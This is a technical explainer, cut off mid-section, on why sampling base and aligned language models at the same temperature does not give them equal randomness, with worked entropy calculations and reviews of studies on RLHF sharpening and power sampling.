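# Why equal sampling temperature is not an equal footing for base and aligned language models

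## Temperature, top-p and the question of a fair comparison

A language model writes by sampling. At each step, it gives every token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability of coming next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two answers to the same prompt therefore usually differ, and how much they differ depends on the model and the sampling settings. The most familiar setting is temperature, a number that makes the draw more or less random.

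Developers build language models in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on instructions, preferences or checkable tasks produces an aligned model, the kind used in chatbots. Researchers have repeatedly found that an aligned model's answers to a prompt resemble one another more than the base model's do. To measure this difference, they have to choose a temperature for sampling from each model, and most use the same one for both. Whether that choice is neutral depends on what temperature does to a probability distribution.

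### From scores to sampled text

At each step the network outputs one score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities, and temperature enters as a divisor. A token with score $u_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ the model's own distribution comes out unchanged. A temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between scores and so favours the leading tokens, while a temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps and lifts the stragglers. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

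| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Tokens that survive a top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 2 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2 |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 3 |

(The last column is explained below.) Changing the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. As $T$ approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which produces the same text every time. At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary becomes about equally likely, including those that make no sense in context.

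Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write the same operation using probabilities instead of scores. They raise each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$, this means squaring the probabilities before rescaling. The formula is equivalent to the softmax version, but it makes it easier to see that temperature transforms whatever distribution training has produced, so its effect depends on the shape of that distribution.

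The second common setting, top-p, deals with the tail of improbable tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) sampled from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, with no adjustment and got incoherent text. They blamed tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough that the program draws one fairly often. After one bad token, the model has to continue a text that already makes little sense.

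Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the example above, at $T = 1$ and $p = 0.9$, the probabilities of the first two tokens add up to 91%, so the program discards the third token and rescales the first two to 73% and 27%.

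The size of the set changes at each step. After "The capital of France is", a single token may hold nearly all the probability, while after "My favourite" there may be hundreds of reasonable continuations. Holtzman and colleagues put the usual range at between one and a thousand candidates. Programs that use both settings generally apply temperature before the top-p cut, so a higher temperature also lets more tokens through, as the last column of the table shows.

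### Entropy and the effective number of choices

To compare the randomness of two distributions one needs a number for it. The standard choice is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which measures average uncertainty in units called nats. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Few people have a feel for nats, so it helps to take the exponential, $e^H$. This is the effective number of choices: how many equally likely options would be just as uncertain.

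A fair die has an entropy of $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats, and its effective number of choices is 6. If the die is loaded so that the six comes up half the time and every other face one time in ten, the entropy drops to 1.50 nats and the effective number to about 4.5. With the six at 90% and the other faces at 2% each, the effective number is 1.6. All six faces can still turn up, but the result is less uncertain than a fair coin flip. Similarly, the three-token example has 1.6 effective choices at $T = 0.5$, 2.3 at $T = 1$ and 2.8 at $T = 2$.

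Ecologists also use the exponential of the entropy to count the species in a community when some are common and others rare. Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that it is the only measure that changes smoothly as the probabilities change, equals $n$ for $n$ equally likely options, and combines correctly when one choice leads to another, as when a model writes one token after another.

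An answer is a long chain of such choices, so readers need to know whether a researcher has measured the entropy of a single token, the average over the tokens of an answer, or the entropy of whole answers. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) connects the last two by treating generation as a walk down a branching tree. If $H$ is the entropy of whole answers of $N$ tokens, the tree has an effective $e^{H}$ endpoints, and the branching factor, or effective number of choices per token, is $e^{H/N}$.

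Small differences in the branching factor compound quickly. At 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token answer has about 80 million effective versions, while at 1.5 it has about $4 \times 10^{17}$. Many of those versions would be paraphrases of one another, though, and entropy doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in meaning.

### What alignment training does

Several kinds of further training can turn a base model into an aligned one, and they may not all change its output distribution in the same way.

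Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on examples of requests paired with good responses. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with a list of similar questions about other countries, while a fine-tuned model answers Paris.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

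Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, describes it as RLHF with a verification function in place of the reward model.

The Tülu 3 recipe applies the three kinds of training in that order, but recipes vary a great deal, and some developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. "Aligned model" can therefore refer to models trained in different ways. A finding about a model after SFT may not hold for the same model two stages later.

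### Measuring variety in the answers

Entropy describes the distribution that a model samples from. Most studies of diversity look instead at the sampled answers, and their measures capture quite different things. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on AI-written code, observes that two programs sampled from one prompt may differ only in the name of a variable or may use different algorithms.

Lexical diversity is variation in wording, typically measured by counting the distinct words and short phrases in a set of answers. Semantic diversity is variation in meaning. To measure it, researchers use a separate model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, and take the average distance between pairs of embeddings. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) use both measures in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*,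 along with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different meanings in a set of answers. Sixteen answers with the same meaning score 1, and 16 completely unrelated answers score 16.

For tasks with a right answer, pass@k measures success as the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, while a second model solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model stays at 50% because its attempts repeat one another, while the second reaches 99.9%.

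### One setting, two models

Studies usually find that aligned models score lower than base models on measures of this kind, especially semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues follow the usual design for these studies. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models, including the base model and models from successive stages of alignment training. To keep the comparison controlled, they set the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95 for every version, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0.

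There is a good case for using the same settings for both models. Only the models then vary, and the researcher cannot pick, consciously or not, the temperature that produces the more striking result. Benchmark scores are sensitive enough to make this a real concern. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 project most evaluations varied by 0.25 to 1.5 points (one standard deviation) between runs of an identical setup, and that changing the prompt or sampling parameters can move scores by more than that.

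But setting two models to the same temperature does not make them equally random. When the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5, a fair die keeps its 6 effective choices, while a die that lands on six half the time falls from 4.5 to about 2. Aligned models are measurably more like the loaded die. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also found that instruction tuning and a lower temperature push entropy in the same direction. A gap in diversity at a shared temperature could therefore come from two different changes. Training may have only sharpened every distribution as a lower temperature does, in which case a higher temperature would undo it exactly. Or it may have changed which answers are likely, and no temperature can reverse that.

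Researchers have several ways of setting up the comparison, and each suits a different question.

| Protocol | What the researcher does | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature-matched comparison | Samples both models at the same temperature and top-p | How varied are the raw distributions? |
| Entropy-matched comparison | Moves one model's temperature until both models have about the same output entropy | How varied are the outputs at equal randomness? |
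| Temperature sweep | Samples each model at many temperatures and compares the resulting curves | How much diversity does each model offer at a given quality? |
| Tuned-per-model comparison | Samples each model at the setting that is best for it by a stated criterion | What can each model do at its best? |

The first row needs a qualification, because the program samples from the distributions exactly as training left them only at $T = 1$ with no top-p cut. Yang and colleagues stay close to that, with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Karouzos and colleagues use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so they compare two distributions that the settings have reshaped. Both studies use the same temperature for the base and aligned models, but there is no reason to expect the same gap in both.

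Matching entropy requires choosing which entropy to match and what to match it to. The target need not be another model. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) looks for the temperature at which a model's output has the same entropy as its training text. A more serious problem is that noise raises entropy just as a wider range of ideas does. Verine and colleagues separate precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, from recall, the share of plausible text that the model covers. Raising the temperature always increases entropy, but it need not increase recall. Two models can therefore have the same entropy when one's randomness produces different answers and the other's produces mistakes.

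Lower temperatures tend to improve the text but reduce its variety. Sampling a model at a range of temperatures and plotting quality against diversity gives its quality-diversity curve. If one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, the result does not depend on any single setting. If the curves cross, which model is better depends on how much quality the user is willing to give up for diversity.

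The tuned-per-model comparison picks one setting for each model, and the best setting can depend heavily on the criterion. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the best temperature for one 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 when it had a single attempt at each problem and 0.8 when it had a hundred. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) compares models that differ in their pretraining and, for each value of $k$, reports each model's best pass@k across five temperatures from 0.5 to 0.9. These scores are optimistic, since a user would not know the best temperature in advance, but every model gets the same advantage.

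These comparisons don't show how varied the answers that users receive are. Chatbot users get an aligned model at whatever temperature and top-p the provider or application has set, and hardly anyone outside research talks to a base model. Measuring the variety of users' answers requires sampling the deployed model at its deployed settings, even if those settings don't allow a matched comparison and aren't the best available.

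## What one temperature does to two different distributions

A few lines of calculus show how much randomness remains in each of two models sampled at the same temperature. A four-token example then shows how far changing only that temperature can widen or narrow the gap between them.

### How fast entropy responds to temperature

Write $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ (the $u_i$ of the softmax formula above) and $Z$ for the sum of $e^{z_j/T}$ over all tokens. Then $p_i = e^{z_i/T}/Z$, so $\ln p_i = z_i/T - \ln Z$. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

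$$H = \ln Z - \frac{\mu}{T}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i p_i z_i$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, with each token weighted by its probability. Now differentiate with respect to $T$. The first term contributes $-\mu/T^2$. The second contributes $+\mu/T^2$, which cancels it, and $-\frac{1}{T}\frac{d\mu}{dT}$, which is all that remains.

To find how the average score moves, differentiate the probabilities:

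$$\frac{dp_i}{dT} = \frac{p_i(\mu - z_i)}{T^2}$$

Tokens with above-average scores lose probability as the temperature rises, and the rest gain it. Multiplying by $z_i$ and summing gives $\frac{d\mu}{dT} = -\mathrm{Var}(z)/T^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

The variance here uses the probabilities at temperature $T$, so it changes with $T$. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves the same result in terms of $1/T$. *Jeva* (2026) derives it in the form above, but for the attention weights inside a network instead of output tokens.

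A variance is never negative, so raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single token choice, and always increases it unless all the scores are equal. Mattei and Loureiro point to an older theorem which implies that, for any $k$, the combined probability of the $k$ most likely tokens cannot rise with temperature. Most reasonable measures of spread therefore move in the same direction as entropy.

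The size of the effect can differ between two models, and the formula shows why. Suppose two tokens have scores $s$ apart, and the less likely one has probability $p$. The variance of the score is $p(1-p)s^2$. Widening the gap increases $s^2$ but shrinks $p$ roughly like $e^{-s/T}$, so once the gap is large enough, the variance falls. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others add almost nothing to the variance, even if their scores are very different, because the sampler almost never draws them.

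The next table starts from a distribution used throughout this section, with four tokens that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each row gives the slope $dH/dT$ at a temperature of 1 after these probabilities are raised to a power and rescaled to sum to 1.

| Power | Probability of the top token | Slope of entropy at $T = 1$ (nats per unit of temperature) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.18 |
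| 3 | 64% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 84% | 0.59 |
| 12 | 97% | 0.37 |
| 30 | 99.98% | 0.01 |

So a sharper distribution is not automatically a less responsive one. Cubing the probabilities makes the entropy almost three times as sensitive to temperature as before. Only when the distribution is very peaked does the sensitivity collapse. This matters for generated text because the shape of the distribution changes from one token to the next. At positions where the model is close to certain, a moderate change of temperature does next to nothing, and almost all of the extra variety comes from the few positions where there was already a real choice. (The branching factors in the next section give an idea of how few those are in aligned models.)

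### Four tokens at several temperatures

Suppose the base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and alignment training cubes these and rescales them to sum to 1. The aligned model's probabilities are then 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. This change only sharpens the distribution, since the tokens keep their order and the most likely one gains probability from the rest. Here are the effective numbers of choices when both models use the same temperature.

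| Shared temperature | Base model | Aligned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.94 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 3.60 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 3.95 | 1.01 |

The two models don't change from row to row, but a researcher working at $T = 0.5$ would report that the base model has 80% more effective choices than the aligned model, while one working at $T = 3$ would report 10% more. The ratio peaks at about 1.86, near a temperature of 0.35, and tends to 1 at both extremes, because both models approach one effective choice at low temperatures and four at high temperatures. Between those limits, the aligned model needs three times the base model's temperature to reach the same entropy.

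A top-p cut widens the relative gap further. With $p = 0.85$ and $T = 1$, the base model keeps three tokens, since its two most likely tokens add up to only 0.7. The aligned model keeps two, which already add up to 0.91. After rescaling, the effective numbers of tokens are 2.89 and 1.84, so their ratio rises from 1.48 to 1.57.

The settings in the two studies compared earlier also produce different ratios for these four tokens. The ratio is 1.57 at the temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.9 that Yang and colleagues chose, and 1.67 at the temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 that Karouzos and colleagues chose. This difference comes entirely from the settings, though its size in a toy example is not an estimate of the difference in real models.

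### When a higher temperature restores the base model

Under pure sharpening, the loss is reversible. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalizes, so a temperature of 3 takes the cube root of the aligned model's probabilities and returns exactly 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. More generally, if training raises the base probabilities to a power $\alpha$, the aligned model at temperature $\alpha T$ has the same distribution as the base model at temperature $T$, for every $T$. Top-p preserves this match if the program applies it after the temperature. The two models would then have the same quality-diversity curve, and a gap at a shared temperature would only show that the aligned model needs a higher temperature to match the base model.

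A single temperature can undo the sharpening from training only if training raised the probabilities to the same power at every position in the text. If training cubes the probabilities at one token and raises them to the sixth power at the next, a temperature of 3 restores the first distribution but leaves the second squared.

Even with a uniform power, real alignment training would have to preserve the order of the tokens, aim at a power of the base distribution, and act on single tokens as temperature does. There are good reasons to doubt that it does any of these.

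### Changes in the order of the answers

Reversing the aligned probabilities gives the four tokens 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. The entropy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on which token has which probability. This model has 2.43 effective choices at $T = 1$ and 3.60 at $T = 3$, the same as the base model at $T = 1$. But its probabilities at $T = 3$ are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the base model's most likely token is this model's least likely. Entropy alone therefore can't distinguish this model from the purely sharpened one at any temperature.

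Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, generalize this to what temperature can and cannot achieve. They base their diversity measure on the chance that two independent answers to a prompt coincide, $\sum p_i^2$. One divided by that chance is the inverse Simpson index. Like the exponential of entropy, it is an effective number of choices and equals $n$ for $n$ equally likely answers, but it gives rare answers less weight. For the four tokens, the index is 3.33 in the base model and 2.04 in the aligned one.

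Their results concern temperature applied to the probabilities of whole answers, and they assume a finite list of possible answers. Let $S$ be the number of answers with a nonzero probability, and $g$ the number tied for most likely, which is usually 1. As the temperature runs from zero to infinity, the effective number of answers takes every value strictly between $g$ and $S$. The proof is short. At very low temperatures, all the probability sits on the $g$ leading answers, and at very high ones it spreads evenly over all $S$. In between, the effective number changes continuously and never decreases as the temperature rises, so it cannot skip a value. (If all the answers are equally likely to begin with, the interval shrinks to a single point and temperature does nothing.)

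In the four-token example, changing the temperature can give the base model, the sharpened model and the reversed one any diversity between 1 and 4. It is therefore easy to match the diversity of two models, and a match is weak evidence that they have become similar. Skobelev and colleagues show that the tempered model equals its target only if the target was already a power of the model.

The reason lies in how temperature acts on pairs of answers. If a model gives answers $a$ and $b$ the probabilities $q(a)$ and $q(b)$, then at temperature $T$

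$$\ln\frac{q_T(a)}{q_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

Temperature divides the log-odds of every pair of answers by the same positive number. This doesn't change the sign of the log-odds, so the more likely of two answers stays more likely at every temperature. Adjusting the temperature to correct one pair also changes the others.

In one of their examples, a model gives six outcomes the probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, while the target has peaks at both ends: 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30. The target's inverse Simpson index is 4, which is well inside the model's interval. A temperature of about 1.5 gives the model the same index, but the model still assigns the last outcome a probability of less than 5%, compared with 30% in the target.

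The upper end of the interval is a weak restriction. A softmax gives every token some probability, so $S$ is the number of all token strings up to the maximum length. That number is enormous, and most of the strings are nonsense. For real models, the number of samples is the limit that matters. If a group of good answers has a combined probability of one in a million at the chosen temperature, a thousand samples have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them. Raising the temperature may make those answers more likely, but it does the same for bad answers with similarly low probabilities. For a simplified model, Verine and colleagues prove that coverage of plausible text eventually falls as temperature rises.

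Mattei and Loureiro restate a known theorem that, under mild conditions, the tempered distribution is the closest to the original of all distributions with the same entropy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Heating an aligned model until its entropy equals the base model's therefore changes the aligned model as little as possible for that entropy. The procedure does not otherwise move the aligned model towards the base model.

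### What reward training aims at

The order of the answers can also survive training without temperature being able to undo it. For a given prompt, developers who use RLHF with the usual penalty look for the distribution $\pi$ over whole answers $y$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The starting model is often a fine-tuned one, but the rest of this section assumes it is the base model, which does not change the argument.

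*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives $\ln \pi(y) = \ln \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta + \text{constant}$, or

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret KL-penalised RL as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward providing the evidence. They note that without the penalty, maximising the reward drives the model to a degenerate distribution.

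Pure sharpening would make $\ln \pi^*$ equal to $\alpha \ln \pi_0$ plus a constant. The solution has this form only if the reward is $\beta(\alpha - 1)\ln \pi_0(y)$, up to a constant, which means the developers would have to reward each answer only for being likely under the base model. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, deliberately do this in an experiment described below.

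Training on ordinary human preferences probably also includes some sharpening in the strict sense. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to favour answers with a higher probability under base models, even when the answers are equally correct. But people also prefer answers that are polite, accurate or well laid out, and the base model's probabilities don't track those qualities closely.

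Suppose that the reward function rewards only the first of the four tokens, as a program that checks answers might, and that $\beta$ is such that $e^{r/\beta} = 4$ for that token and 1 for the others. The weights become 1.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to about 0.73, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.05. Training has not changed the order of the tokens or the relative odds of the other three, which are still 3 to 2 to 1. A higher temperature lowers the first token's share but also flattens those odds. The next table compares this model with the two earlier ones, each at the temperature that gives it the base model's 3.60 effective choices.

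| How training changed the base model | Probabilities at $T = 1$ | Matching temperature | Probabilities at that temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubed the probabilities | 0.64, 0.27, 0.08, 0.01 | 3 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Cubed them and reversed the order | 0.01, 0.08, 0.27, 0.64 | 3 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Rewarded the first token | 0.73, 0.14, 0.09, 0.05 | about 2.35 | 0.45, 0.22, 0.19, 0.14 |

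Only the first row recovers the base model.

Preference data in which raters disagree gives a more extreme case. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers raters choosing between two answers. It shows that, at the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it. The paper puts typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent lies between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer, the starting model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time.

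Training has, in a sense, severely sharpened the raters' preference rather than the starting model's distribution. Applying a temperature of 10 to the two answers gives 80 to 20, which matches the split among the raters. The split approaches the starting model's 50 to 50 only as the temperature goes to infinity.

These formulas describe the end point of training, which actual runs only approach. They are still the best guide to the direction of training, which is not generally towards a power of the base distribution.

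### Token temperature and whole-answer temperature

So far each answer has been a single choice. Real answers are long, and temperature can be applied to them in two different ways. Programs that generate text apply it to each token in turn. In principle, one could instead raise the probability of each whole answer to the power $1/T$ and rescale over all possible answers. Doing this exactly is infeasible for all but very short text, because there are too many possible answers to sum over. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call the token-by-token method myopic in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*.

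Suppose a base model starts its answer with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. There is only one way to continue after A, but ten equally likely ways after B. The answer that starts with A therefore has a probability of 0.5, and each of the ten that start with B has 0.05. Now suppose training squares the probability of each whole answer. The A answer gets a weight of 0.25, and the B answers get 0.0025 each, or 0.025 together. After rescaling, the model starts with A 91% of the time.

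This purely sharpens the distribution over whole answers, and a whole-answer temperature of 2 would reverse it exactly. But the temperature setting available to a user works on tokens. A token temperature of 2 changes the odds of A against B from 10 to 1 to $\sqrt{10}$ to 1, so A still comes first 76% of the time. Getting A down to 50% would take an infinite token temperature. The probabilities of the ten continuations relative to each other don't change, because they were already equal. Measured by the entropy of whole answers, the base model had 6.3 effective answers. Squaring reduced that to 1.7, and a token temperature of 2 raises it only to 3.0.

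The discrepancy arises because the weight that whole-answer sharpening gives a token depends on how probability is divided among the answers that start with it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares the next-token weights under the two operations and proves that they differ. Sampling at a low token temperature adds up the probabilities of all the answers that start with a token, then raises the total to a power. Whole-answer sharpening raises each answer's probability to the power first, then adds up the results. For B in the example, the first gives $(10 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.25$ and the second gives $10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.025$.

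Talwar and colleagues write the same thing as a correction. At each step, the whole-answer distribution for a power $\alpha$ is

$$\pi_\alpha(x_t \mid \text{text so far}) \propto p(x_t \mid \text{text so far})^\alpha \times \zeta(x_t)$$

where the look-ahead factor $\zeta(x_t)$ is the sum, over every possible continuation after $x_t$, of that continuation's probability raised to the power $\alpha$. Token temperature supplies the first factor and leaves out the second. In the example, the look-ahead factor is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. It penalises any token that leaves many options open, which is how sharpening whole answers removes variety that no token temperature puts back in the right place.

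Shih and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, which occurs when the temperature is lowered. A model assigns a probability of 0.3 each to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and the remaining 0.1 to irrelevant answers. Lowering the whole-answer temperature removes the irrelevant answers and leaves each action with a probability of one third. Lowering the token temperature favours "tap" as the first word, because two of the actions start with it, and pushes the probability of "close door" towards zero.

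Slocum and colleagues point out that whole-answer temperature preserves the order of the answers by probability, as in the result of Skobelev and colleagues, while token temperature can change it. The method of Slocum and colleagues trains a whole-answer temperature into the model by splitting the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards entropy and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. Shih and colleagues also use further training, because no adjustment at sampling time that takes little compute can apply a whole-answer temperature.

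Raising the token temperature can also lower the diversity of a model's answers. In an example by Skobelev and colleagues, a model stops at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise continues to one of 100 equally likely endings. A higher temperature pushes the first choice towards 50/50, so the model stops early more often and the inverse Simpson index of the answers falls from 6.1 towards 4.0. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model with the same property, although its entropy dips by only about 2%.

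*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a related breakdown in a real model. The study sampled 20,480 ten-token continuations of a prompt at each temperature from Pythia 70M, a very small base model, and tracked the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the continuation at $T = 1$. Under a whole-answer temperature, this average can only rise or stay level as $T$ rises. At very low token temperatures, it sometimes fell as $T$ rose, meaning that slightly more randomness produced text that was more probable overall. Evidently, always choosing the most probable next token does not guarantee the most probable text. The effect appeared close to zero temperature in a tiny model, so it is weak evidence of how often users would see it at ordinary settings.

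The distinction matters for reinforcement learning because the reward in the objective above applies to the whole answer. Even in the special case where the optimum is a power of the base model, it is a power of the distribution over whole answers, so raising the sampling temperature for each token would not reverse it.

### Testing the sharpening account with powers of the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, mostly in the context of RLVR on mathematics and code. On the sharpening account, the base model can already produce the trained model's reasoning, and training makes it more frequent. One way to test this is to sample from a power of the base model's whole-answer distribution, which should give similar results without training if the account is right.

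Karan and Du ran this test with a power of 4. They could not sample from the distribution directly, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from distributions known only up to a constant factor. Their program generates text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random position, regenerates everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are under the base model, correcting for how likely each was to be proposed. This process generates roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

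They compared the results with those of a model trained on competition mathematics using GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy with one answer per problem on mathematics problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
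| Base model, low token temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovers close to nine-tenths of GRPO's gain on MATH500 and beats GRPO on HumanEval. Lowering the base model's token temperature alone (second row) recovers about two-thirds of the gain on MATH500. So a good part of what looks like an effect of RL when the models are compared at the same temperature can be obtained by sampling the base model at a lower one.

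*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which proposes a faster method, takes these results as strong support for the view that the abilities attributed to RL are largely latent in the base model. But two methods can be similarly accurate while sampling from different distributions, and Karan and Du's own diversity results suggest that these two do. As the number of attempts per problem grew, the GRPO model's pass@k levelled off, while power sampling's stayed well above it and eventually met the base model's. GRPO's answers were also more concentrated among those most probable under the base model. If GRPO had produced the fourth power of the base distribution and the sampler had drawn from it, the two would have been equally diverse.

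Talwar and colleagues question whether the sampler drew from the power distribution at all. Long pieces of text differ so much in probability that the accept-or-reject step nearly always keeps the more probable version, whatever the power. This would explain why Karan and Du found that accuracy was fairly stable for any power of 2 or more, which they took as a sign of robustness.

A rival method that keeps a population of partial answers and resamples them did no better. With 64 partial answers, the effective number fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the remaining answers shared only six distinct beginnings. The method scored 70.6% on MATH500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, while a much cruder procedure that copies the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens scored 70.0%. These methods seem to work by searching for probable text, and the power distribution seems to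 contribute little to their results.

To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models towards it with the log-probability reward described above. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then scored 78.4% on MATH500, against 75.4% with low token temperature alone, and 41.0% on GPQA, against 35.1%. But for Phi-3.5-mini, training gave lower accuracy on MATH500 than the population method did. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were far too short, so it has no reported score.

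That collapse follows from the mathematics. Every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so short answers tend to have higher probabilities, and raising those probabilities to the fourth power increases that advantage. In Karan and Du's experiment, RL instead increased the average length of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH500 problems from 600 tokens to 671. The models are related but not identical, and a smaller power might not cause a collapse. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL produces a power of the base model's whole-answer distribution. They don't contradict the looser claim that RL makes good answers more frequent when the base model could already produce them.

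Sharpening doesn't always reduce useful variety. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a power of only 1.5, its pass@k at large $k$ rose, although higher powers lowered it. A mildly sharpened model has lower entropy, but fewer of its attempts are wasted, and some correct solutions that were previously too rare to be sampled begin to appear.

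## How much sharper aligned models are

How much a shared temperature distorts a comparison depends on how sharp the two models already are. Sampled answers give only indirect evidence of sharpness, but researchers can read token probabilities directly from open models. Yang and colleagues did this for several pairs of base and aligned models, using the branching factor.

### Estimating the branching factor

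The branching factor is $e^{H/N}$, where $H$ is the entropy of whole answers of $N$ tokens. Computing $H$ exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor from 50 sampled answers per prompt:

$$\hat{B} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} h_i\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the uncertainty per token of answer $i$. For a short answer, it is the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the answer. For a long answer, computing these entropies takes too much memory, so $h_i$ is instead the average of $-\ln p$ over the sampled tokens. At each step, the expected value of $-\ln p$ is the entropy, so the difference between the two averages is noise that shrinks as the text grows. In practice, about 20 tokens are enough to make them nearly equal.

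Fifty samples miss some of the rare branches, so the estimate is too low. It kept rising when Yang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. They consider the ratio between a base model and its aligned version more reliable than either estimate alone. Even the ratio may be too low, since the base model has more rare branches to miss. Ratios also avoid the problem that models with different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

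The main experiments use Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The tasks are exam questions from MMLU (a large multiple-choice benchmark), news articles, stories, continuations of random strings, and writing that must avoid certain words.

### A gap of two to five times, and more at the start

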